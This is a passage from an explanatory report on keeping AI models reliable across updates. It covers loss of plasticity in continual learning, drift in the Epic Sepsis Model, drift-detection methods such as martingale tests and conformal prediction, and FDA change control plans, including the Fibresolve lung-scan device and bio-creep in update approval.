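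The method computes the worst case with interval arithmetic. If an input is 2 and its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The method carries such ranges through every layer to the output.

In one experiment, a network that classified pictures of clothing was 95.3% accurate after its first task. The researchers required its worst-case accuracy on that task to stay at least 95% as high, which guarantees that it never falls below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%, however many tasks follow. The guarantee covers only the images in the training set, so accuracy could be lower on new images that differ from those.

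The room for learning shrinks because each task's intervals must fit inside the previous ones. Suppose the first task allows a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second task works best at 1.05. InterContiNet centers each interval on the chosen weight, so the widest one that fits runs from 1.0 to 1.1. The third task then has at most half the original range, and less if the second task needs a narrower interval to protect its accuracy, so a stricter guarantee uses up the range faster.

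After 20 tasks in one experiment, the network could still learn. But a machine updated monthly would go through 120 updates in ten years, and according to the paper, the intervals could eventually close completely. The guarantee can also come with much lower accuracy. After five tasks with clothing, average accuracy was 93%, compared with 96% for a network that had learned everything together. With colour photographs, it was 69%, compared with 91%, and conventional training with no protection also reached 69%.

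More recent methods certify properties other than accuracy. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest connected region of weights in which every point satisfies a given specification. They can then move any update into this region, whatever data or algorithm produced it. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies a certified region to reinforcement learning, so that a policy keeps its safe behaviour on an old task while it learns a new one. This guarantee is closer to what a safety tolerance requires, but the method has to check every safety-critical state, so it works only if the states and actions are discrete and finite. It therefore does not cover a robot arm that moves through a continuous range of positions.

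### Disputes about the cause and the cure

Later researchers have confirmed that networks lose plasticity under conventional training, but they disagree about the remedies. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that conventionally trained networks lost plasticity on every problem. Continual backpropagation failed when the classes arrived in increments, and L2 regularization failed on the pairs of ImageNet classes, although Dohare and colleagues had found that each remedy worked on the problem where it failed here. A maker would therefore need to test a remedy on its own network and data.

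Liu and Mou argue that the usual experiments exaggerate the problem because their tasks change abruptly. When they blended each set of random labels into the next in steps of 2%, the network's accuracy stayed nearly perfect, but with abrupt changes it dropped sharply after 20 tasks. Real machines face both gradual changes, such as bearing wear, and abrupt ones, such as a new gripping tool. Networks can also get worse without abrupt changes. The simulated ant collapsed even when friction stayed constant, and very small networks in another of the 2024 experiments got worse although their inputs changed slowly.

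Storing old examples may also help. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) report that loss of plasticity disappeared in several kinds of task when they added a memory of past data and processed it with a Transformer, the type of network used in language models.

### Large pretrained models

A larger network has more spare units, so it might keep its ability to learn. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested this on eight language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per language, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese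 to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones did so later. The researchers describe the effect as relatively small. They estimate when it begins as follows:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks the model has learned from. Doubling the model's size delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the largest model tested. It still roughly fits *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite as finding that models of this size adapted less well to new tasks after more than 2 trillion tokens of training.

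The three models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes cannot be the only cause. Neither the number of inactive units nor the size of the weights reliably tracked the decline. In the model with 12 million parameters, learning kept slowing after the fifth cycle even though the share of inactive units had stopped rising. Engineers therefore cannot tell whether a network has lost plasticity just by counting its inactive units.

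Resetting is less attractive for a pretrained model. *FIRE* (2026) reports that fully resetting a small language model before further training gave worse results than not resetting it, because the reset erased useful knowledge.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that large robot policies pretrained on images, text and demonstrations keep their old skills well. However, a robot that remembers its old tasks may still become slower at learning new ones.

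### A race car on a slippery floor

Evidence from physical robots is scarce, and *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have hardly explored the problem in flying robots. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) used continual backpropagation on a small race car. The car learned on four tracks in turn and then had 15 minutes to adapt to a fifth, on polished concrete with 30% to 39% less friction.

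After 15 minutes, all three trained versions of the car were faster than a leading conventional controller, with an average lap of 10.44 seconds against 10.97. But the researchers also penalised changes from the initial weights and emphasised recent data, so the result does not isolate the effect of continual backpropagation. They compared their method with ordinary continued training only in simulation, where their method was faster (8.54 seconds against 9.22).

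The car learned for little more than an hour in total, so the experiment shows quick adaptation but does not show lasting plasticity. It also gives another reason not to rely on counts of dead units, because a version pretrained on stored data had almost no dead units but was the slowest, at 12.13 seconds.

Adapting to the new track was itself risky. When Siegert and colleagues first had the car adapt without any stored experience from the old tracks, it soon began to drive as it had at the start of its training. A person had to hold down a safety button whenever the car drove itself.

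### Ten years of updates

A machine updated weekly receives about 520 updates in ten years. The experiments don't show whether that is too many, because the decline began after one change in friction for the ant, after seven updates in the experiment with 100 classes, and only after hundreds of billions of tokens for the largest language models. The tasks are also artificial. A warehouse arm never has to handle scrambled pixels, and most of next year's packages will resemble this year's.

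The experiments do show that good performance in the first year is weak evidence of good performance in the tenth. An acceptance test measures how well the current version works, but not whether the machine can still learn from the next change. The Vietnamese test suggests a way to check this. At regular intervals, the maker could train a copy of the network on a task it has never seen, using a fixed amount of data, and compare it with a fresh network trained on the same data. If the copy did worse by more than a stated margin, the maker would replace the network. The maker could then measure plasticity and set a limit on its loss, as with the warehouse arm's drop rate.

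A network that keeps its plasticity and average accuracy may still become dangerous, because an average does not show which cases fail. Suppose a robot's camera network has a guaranteed accuracy of 90.5% on its training images, and people appear in 5% of them. The guarantee would still hold if the network misclassified every image of a person. Retraining could cause this failure even while average accuracy improved. Software agents can lose safe behaviour in a similar way. The maker therefore needs to set a separate limit on missed people and check that the network meets it by testing on images of people after every update.

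## A hospital sepsis model whose patients changed

A model that never updates can also start to miss cases as the people it serves change. Hospitals had this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems makes the software many US hospitals use for patient records. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

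The first version is a fixed formula that combines items from a patient's record into a risk score every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted this version.

### The validation at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

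At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more cases.

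Much of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could get credit for recognising sepsis that a doctor had already recognised. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong.

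### April 2020

The hospital turned the model off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was producing spurious alerts. Nurses were the first to notice and reported too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

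Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of this rise had nothing to do with the model's accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the number of patients fell by 35% and those who remained were sicker. If only patients who never triggered alerts had stayed away, and the number of alerts had not changed, the share would have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The study did not measure accuracy, so its figures don't show how many of the extra alerts were false.

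Most drift is slower. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examines a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on the earlier patients. A nurse would be unlikely to notice such a change spread over nine years.

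### Poor transfer and later drift

The model performed poorly from the start of the Michigan validation, which ended before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain the results. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they record and treat illness, so a model that works well in one may not work well in another. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

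The remedy for poor transfer is to test the model at the hospital before anyone relies on it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running the model silently, so that it calculates scores but does not show them to clinicians. The hospital can then choose its own threshold, retrain the model on its own records or reject it.

Drift requires continued checks after release, because a good result in a local test in 2019 would not have protected the hospital in April 2020. The local test is still needed, since a monitor that compares this month's error rate with last month's would not detect a model that had been poor since its first day. When drift is sudden, the hospital may have too few recent cases to retrain on, and a retrained version may need a regulator's approval. Turning off the alerts was sensible because doctors could return to their ordinary practice, much as the taxiing aircraft could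 fall back on its brakes.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. It consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all trained it locally. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

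| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, run silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. The new one was better at every site, although most of its alerts were still false. Local testing also matters for choosing the threshold, because if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

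Results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the new version silently at nine hospitals. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. A tolerance for such a model therefore has to specify the definition. They also calculated the AUC for each week and found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months.

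Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local training. When they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly results are closer to what a nurse answering the alerts experiences.

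### Comparing inputs and tracking errors

The quickest way to detect drift is to compare the records the model receives now with those it received when it worked well. A hospital might track the average age of its patients, the share with a fever or the share who trigger an alert. This comparison doesn't require diagnoses, so it can reveal a change within days. At the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% in the week of the first COVID-19 case to 11%, 15% and 21% over the next three weeks.

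But not every change in the inputs is harmful, and some harmful changes don't affect the inputs, as when the warehouse's ordinary cartons held heavy bottles. If a new virus replaced some bacterial infections and caused the same number of fevers, the change would show only in the diagnoses.

The other approach is to track the model's errors once outcomes are known. *SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan in which staff review the model every quarter and must validate it again if its AUC falls below 0.72 or the frequency of the condition changes by more than 10%. The first version at Michigan, with an AUC of 0.63, would have failed this test. But a quarterly review would have been too slow for April 2020, when alerts multiplied within three weeks.

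More frequent checks produce more false alarms, as happened with the taxiing aircraft's monitor. If a hospital runs an independent test at the conventional 5% level every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

### A test that staff can read after every patient

Sequential tests solve this problem. One kind works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and keeps betting that the model has got worse. Suppose the tolerance is a 10% error rate. The gambler's money doubles after each error and shrinks by a ninth after each correct prediction. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the money stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

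The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a game with no average gain, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 100 is at most 1 in 100. Staff can therefore check the total after every patient and raise an alarm when it reaches 100, with at most a 1% risk of a false alarm over the model's whole life. If the error rate rises to 20%, a gambler who still has 1 unit typically reaches 100 after about 100 cases, or after about 37 if the rate rises to 30%.

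While the model works well, the gambler tends to lose. After 90 correct predictions and 10 errors, the gambler has lost about 97% of the money, so a later change takes longer to detect. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids this by starting a new gambler at every case and adding up their money. Its guarantee is weaker. With an alarm level of 20,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20,000 cases. At the rate of about 120 hospital stays a day in Michigan Medicine's validation study, false alarms would occur on average no more than once every five and a half months or so.

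### Conformal prediction

These tests need a definition of an error, which is simple for a yes-or-no answer but less obvious for a number. Conformal prediction turns any model's prediction into a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, so an error can be defined as a true value that falls outside the range.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's lactate level, a blood measurement that doctors use to assess sepsis. Staff test it on 99 patients it was not trained on and record how far off each prediction was. The 90th smallest error is 0.8, so for the next patient they report the model's prediction plus or minus 0.8. If the new patient is like the others, the new error, ranked with the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the earlier errors, so the range has a 90% chance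 of containing the true level.

This works for any model, because a bad one gets wide ranges. It requires the patients to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and drift violates this requirement.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all patients. For a yes-or-no question such as sepsis, conformal prediction gives a set of answers that may contain "sepsis", "no sepsis" or both. If 7% of patients have sepsis, a method that always answers "no sepsis" is right for 93% of patients, which exceeds the 90% target even though the method misses every case of sepsis.

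### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the requirement that the data stay the same. Their method adjusts the width of the range after every case:

next error setting = current error setting + step × (target error − observed error)

The observed error is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if the range contained it. With the target and initial setting both at 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the setting to 0.091 and a success raises it to 0.101. A lower setting makes the next range wider. Nine successes offset one miss, so the setting stays level when 10% of the ranges miss.

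The method comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the patients. If the setting falls below 0, the range becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the setting rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss. The setting therefore always stays between −0.01 and 1.01, and this limits how far the errors can add up in either direction. If *a* is the initial setting, the average error differs from the target by at most

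(the larger of *a* and 1 − *a*, plus the step) ÷ (step × number of cases)

After 1,000 cases, this bound is (0.9 + 0.01) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000), or 0.091. After 10,000 cases, it is 0.0091. At Michigan's volume, 1,000 cases would take about eight days and 10,000 about twelve weeks. Most of the 0.091 covers the case where the average error is below the target. The average error after 1,000 cases can exceed the target by at most 0.011, because the setting starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.01.

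Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting how much individual stock prices would fluctuate, using a step of 0.005. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a version with a fixed setting failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its 90% target, with both measured over two-year windows. A larger step adapts faster but makes the width of the ranges vary more.

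### Bad weeks inside a good average

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the one for exchangeable data, because it holds only on average over the stream of cases. A forecaster who gave nine patients an infinitely wide range and the tenth an empty one would also average exactly 10% error, but none of the ranges would help a doctor.

Errors can also arrive together. With a setting of 0.1, the method can miss 12 patients in a row before the range becomes infinitely wide. The risk is greater after a run of successes. After 200 in a row, the setting climbs to 0.3, and the method can then miss 34 patients in a row. Those patients might all be on the same ward in the same week. The long-run average would still be within its bound, but wider ranges this week don't make last week's wrong predictions any safer.

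The model's errors may also all fall on one group, such as patients over 80, even if its average accuracy is good. A hospital would have to track that group's error rate separately, and the smaller the group, the longer it takes to collect enough cases to estimate the rate.

### Telling harmless drift from harmful drift

Adaptive conformal inference widens or narrows its ranges but never raises an alarm when something is wrong. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds an alarm by combining conformal prediction with the gambler's test. For each new case, the method calculates the share of earlier errors that are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the model has become worse, the share tends to be small, and the gambler can make money by betting on small values. Statisticians call the gambler's running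 total a conformal test martingale.

On its own, such a test also raises alarms about harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues therefore run two tests. One looks only at the inputs. When it detects a change, the main test starts giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. They illustrate the possible results with an invented sepsis model that uses only the patient's age:

- If somewhat younger patients arrive, the input test reacts but the main test does not. The model has seen many young patients, so the reweighting works and nobody needs to act.
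- If the patients are much older than any in the training data, both tests react, because there are no similar cases to give more weight to.
- If a new microbe makes children severely ill, only the main test reacts. The ages are the same as before, but their relation to sepsis has changed.

The table shows how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The first two methods have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two average at least 20,000 cases before raising a false alarm.

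| Data | Weighted martingale | Older sequential test | Weighted martingale with Shiryaev-Roberts | Older change detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was more than three times as fast as the older sequential test on every dataset. With Shiryaev-Roberts the advantage was smaller, and it disappeared on the bicycle data. An unweighted martingale was about as fast as the weighted one but raised more needless alarms. On the medical spending data, for example, it raised an alarm after a change that had made its ranges more reliable.

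Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem, which had omitted a condition on how the data may depend on the order of past cases. They say the correction does not affect the experiments. None of the data came from sepsis patients. Each delay is a number of cases whose outcomes are already known.

### Outcomes that arrive late

At 120 patients a day, collecting 116 cases would take about one day, but a hospital does not learn the outcomes that quickly. Under the definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, sepsis requires a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ failure, which may appear up to 24 hours after doctors first suspect an infection. A patient counts as free of sepsis only on leaving hospital.

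This delay especially weakens adaptive conformal inference. If outcomes took two days to arrive, about 240 patients would pass through before the first miss changed the setting, and the limit of 12 misses in a row would no longer apply.

Early outcomes are also unrepresentative. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. If a monitor uses each outcome as soon as it arrives, its early results come mostly from short, simple stays, and false alarms about patients with long, complicated stays are added last. Judging every score after the same interval, such as eight hours, avoids this bias, although the hospital still has to wait for test results and records.

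Some outcomes are never recorded. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their definition omits patients with sepsis who were never treated, and these are the patients for whom an alert would have mattered most.

### Alerts that change the outcome

A good alert leads a doctor to treat the patient, and if the treatment prevents the illness, the alert looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that a model can appear to perform worse as it gets better at preventing harm.

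For example, suppose a model flags 100 out of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would develop sepsis without treatment. Another 20 patients develop sepsis without being flagged. The model's true record is 40 correct alerts out of 100 and 40 of 60 cases caught, or 67%. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 40 cases, the hospital records only 20 correct alerts out of 100 and 20 of 40 cases caught, or 50%. An error monitor might then report drift, and the hospital might turn off a model that had nothing wrong with it.

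Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many cases the alerts prevented. In the example, adding back the 20 prevented cases restores both figures. In their simulations, the corrected values were close to the true ones. However, the estimate requires knowing how effective the treatment is, and no test can rule out a hidden difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, whereas the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

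With sepsis, the bias can also go the other way. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. The patient is then more likely to count as a case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their results, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version went live.

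Running the model silently avoids both biases because nobody acts on the scores, but it also helps no patients. Once the alerts are live, a hospital could withhold them for a random sample of patients and measure the model's accuracy on that group. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically difficult because, once clinicians rely on the alerts, patients without them may be at greater risk.

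## Medical software whose updates are approved in advance

When a medical AI model drifts, its maker can retrain it on data from recent patients, but the retrained model is no longer the product that regulators examined. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Makers have therefore generally had to file a new submission for each significant change.

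In 2022 Congress created an alternative. A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan states what the maker intends to change later, how it will test each change and what results the changed device must achieve. FDA reviews the plan once, and the maker can then release any update that follows it without another submission. (The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception for changes that a maker defined in advance, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.)

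### The three parts of a plan

FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a new edition in August 2025. The new edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** a list of the planned changes, with the performance that the device must reach after each one.
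- **Modification protocol:** the methods for collecting data, retraining the model, evaluating it and releasing the update. Every change on the list needs its own methods and measures.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, with an explanation of how the protocol limits the risks.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar on the earlier edition, explains how a maker decides whether its plan covers a particular update. The maker checks that the update is on the list, that it followed the methods in the protocol, and that the device met the performance requirements. If so, the maker can release the update and record its reasoning. If any check fails, the ordinary rules apply, which usually require a new submission. So a retrained model that falls just short of its target would usually need a new submission, even if retraining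 was on the list.

A maker also needs a new submission to make a major change to what the device is for, and generally to change the plan itself. FDA reviews each plan together with a specific version of the device, so after a significant change outside the plan, the maker has to establish the plan again for the changed device.

A plan approved in advance suits periodic updates much better than online learning. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that such a plan does not give a device general permission to learn on its own.

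### A lung-scan program and its second version

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It labels each scan "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". Doctors use the result as one piece of evidence when deciding whether to order invasive tests such as a biopsy.

FDA authorised the first version in 2024. In the main study, Fibresolve detected IPF in 41% of the 83 patients who had it (its sensitivity) and gave no warning for 87% of the 217 who had other lung diseases (its specificity). A panel of five experts, working from the scans and medical charts, had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 96%.

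FDA's review, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, concludes that the device offers "a small probable benefit" and disagrees with the study's main criteria. The study compared the device's sensitivity with that of the experts, who were following strict rules for diagnosing IPF, but compared its specificity with a fixed 80%. Both comparisons favoured the device. The scans also dated from 2005 to 2018, so FDA required Imvaria to do another study with modern images.

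In November 2025, the FDA cleared a change control plan for Fibresolve (FDA, 2025). The plan allows three kinds of change: a different model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and lung function tests. Each new version must perform about as well as the previous one, or better. The public summary gives no numerical limits.

The limits became public in July 2026, when *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) described the second version. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. The paper describes the plan as part of the 2024 authorisation, but FDA's records describe it as an addition to the original device.

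For the new version, Imvaria trained a second neural network that uses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Fibresolve combines this network's result with the original network's. If any of the extra information is missing, it uses the original network alone. Imvaria trained the second network on data from the same group of patients as the first.

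Imvaria tested both versions on the 300 patients from the original study:

| Measure | Requirement | Result for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity from version 1 | Loss of less than 10 points | Gain of 3.6 points (95% interval: −1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity from version 1 | Loss of less than 10 points | Gain of 1.4 points (95% interval: −0.5 to +3.7) |

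Version 2 passed all four tests, but the improvement is small. It detected 37 of the 83 patients with IPF, up from 34, and gave 26 false warnings, down from 29. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that differences this small could be due to chance.

The overall figures also include scans that the device is not meant for. FDA authorised Fibresolve for scans with slices up to 3 mm thick, and only 137 of the 300 patients had these. In this group, specificity was 84.5%, with a 95% interval from 76.0% to 90.4%. Because the interval extends below 80%, the test does not establish that specificity exceeds 80% in the intended use. FDA had already raised this concern about version 1.

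A 10-point margin is generous for a device that starts at 41%. If version 2 had detected three fewer patients instead of three more, the interval would have run from −9.1 to +1.2 points, and the update would still have passed the comparison with version 1. The 30% minimum would probably have stopped it, because 31 of 83 patients is not significantly above 30% at the usual 5% level. The plan therefore relies heavily on the fixed minimum to stop updates that make the device worse.

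### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined how often makers use this option. It found 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, and only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

Public documents listed the planned modifications for 90% of these 43 plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were available for 72%. The most common way of notifying users of a change was to revise the labelling or instructions.

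A document can mention a protocol without giving enough detail for anyone to check an update. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, FDA recommends that public summaries include the performance requirements for each change. Fibresolve's summary describes its tests only in general terms, so a doctor reading it in 2025 could not have learned that a loss of nearly 10 points might be acceptable.

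Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect unidentified barriers. They may be right, but some of the low uptake has simpler explanations. Plans are optional, and a maker that expects no significant changes does not need one. FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023 but published final guidance only in December 2024, so the makers of many of the 794 devices had to apply without it.

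The other 751 devices can still be updated, because their makers can submit significant changes one at a time and make minor ones without a submission. The figure also doesn't show that these devices are less safe. It may simply mean that most makers are not yet ready to commit to future changes and tests.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose a model detects 90% of patients with a disease, and its approved update plan allows any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the last version. After 20 updates, the model may detect only 70%. Out of 1,000 patients with the disease, it would miss 300 instead of 100, although every update passed its test.

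A one-point loss from a single step would probably go unnoticed, because even a test on 1,000 patients with the disease has a margin of error of about 2 points.

Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. The term comes from trials that aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, the standard can gradually fall. Feng, Emerson and Simon argue in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019; journal version 2021) that the risk is greater for software because makers can produce and release updates so easily.

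Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it improves at least one measure and makes no measure worse by more than a set margin. They don't require it to improve every measure because, although a regulator could prevent bio-creep that way, the rule would also block useful changes, such as one that greatly improves sensitivity and leaves specificity the same.

This rule still permits creep. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. With a margin of 5 points, both updates are acceptable, yet together they leave each measure 1.25 points lower than it was at the start.

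Which earlier version an update is compared with could matter for Fibresolve too. FDA's summary of the plan requires a comparison with "the prior version", while Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a comparison with the version FDA originally authorised. These are the same version for version 2 but will differ for version 3. FDA already guards against one form of gradual drift between products. If a maker seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a plan, it must use the version of that device from before any changes under the plan.

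### Six policies for accepting updates

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for deciding which updates to accept. One accepts every update, and another accepts none. Two others compare each update with a single earlier version, either the latest or the first. The last two compare each update with every version accepted so far and limit the number of mistaken test results.

They ran each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, updates gradually got worse in the alternating way described above. In another, they improved at first and then went through periods of decline and improvement. In a third, the maker retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of patients. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last accepted version.

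| Policy | Gradual decline | Decline and improvement | Growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with all accepted versions, with a limit on mistakes | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| The same, with a higher limit after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |
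| Accept no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

Comparing each update with the latest version failed when updates gradually got worse. That policy accepted about nine of them, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. Comparing with the first version worked well in that case but did badly when updates first improved and then declined. Once the model had become much better than the first version, a bad update could undo most of the gain and still pass. Comparing with all accepted versions avoided both problems.

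In the simulation with growing data, refusing every update was by far the worst policy. However, the simulation exaggerates the gap because the first version was trained on data from only 20 patients, and no maker would release such a model.

The stricter policies were slower to accept good updates. In another simulation, every proposed update improved both measures by 4 points. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 79.0% if the maker accepted every update and 75.3% under the policy with a fixed limit on mistakes. Some patients would therefore have gone undiagnosed while evidence for a better version was still being gathered.

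The policies also rely on good versions continuing to perform well. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the versions change over time, the policy with a fixed limit on mistakes did worse than a frozen model, averaging 68.7% sensitivity against 71.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the earlier error guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same, and looks for policies that work when it changes. A maker using such a policy therefore needs to check for drift, as with the sepsis model.

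### A lifetime error budget

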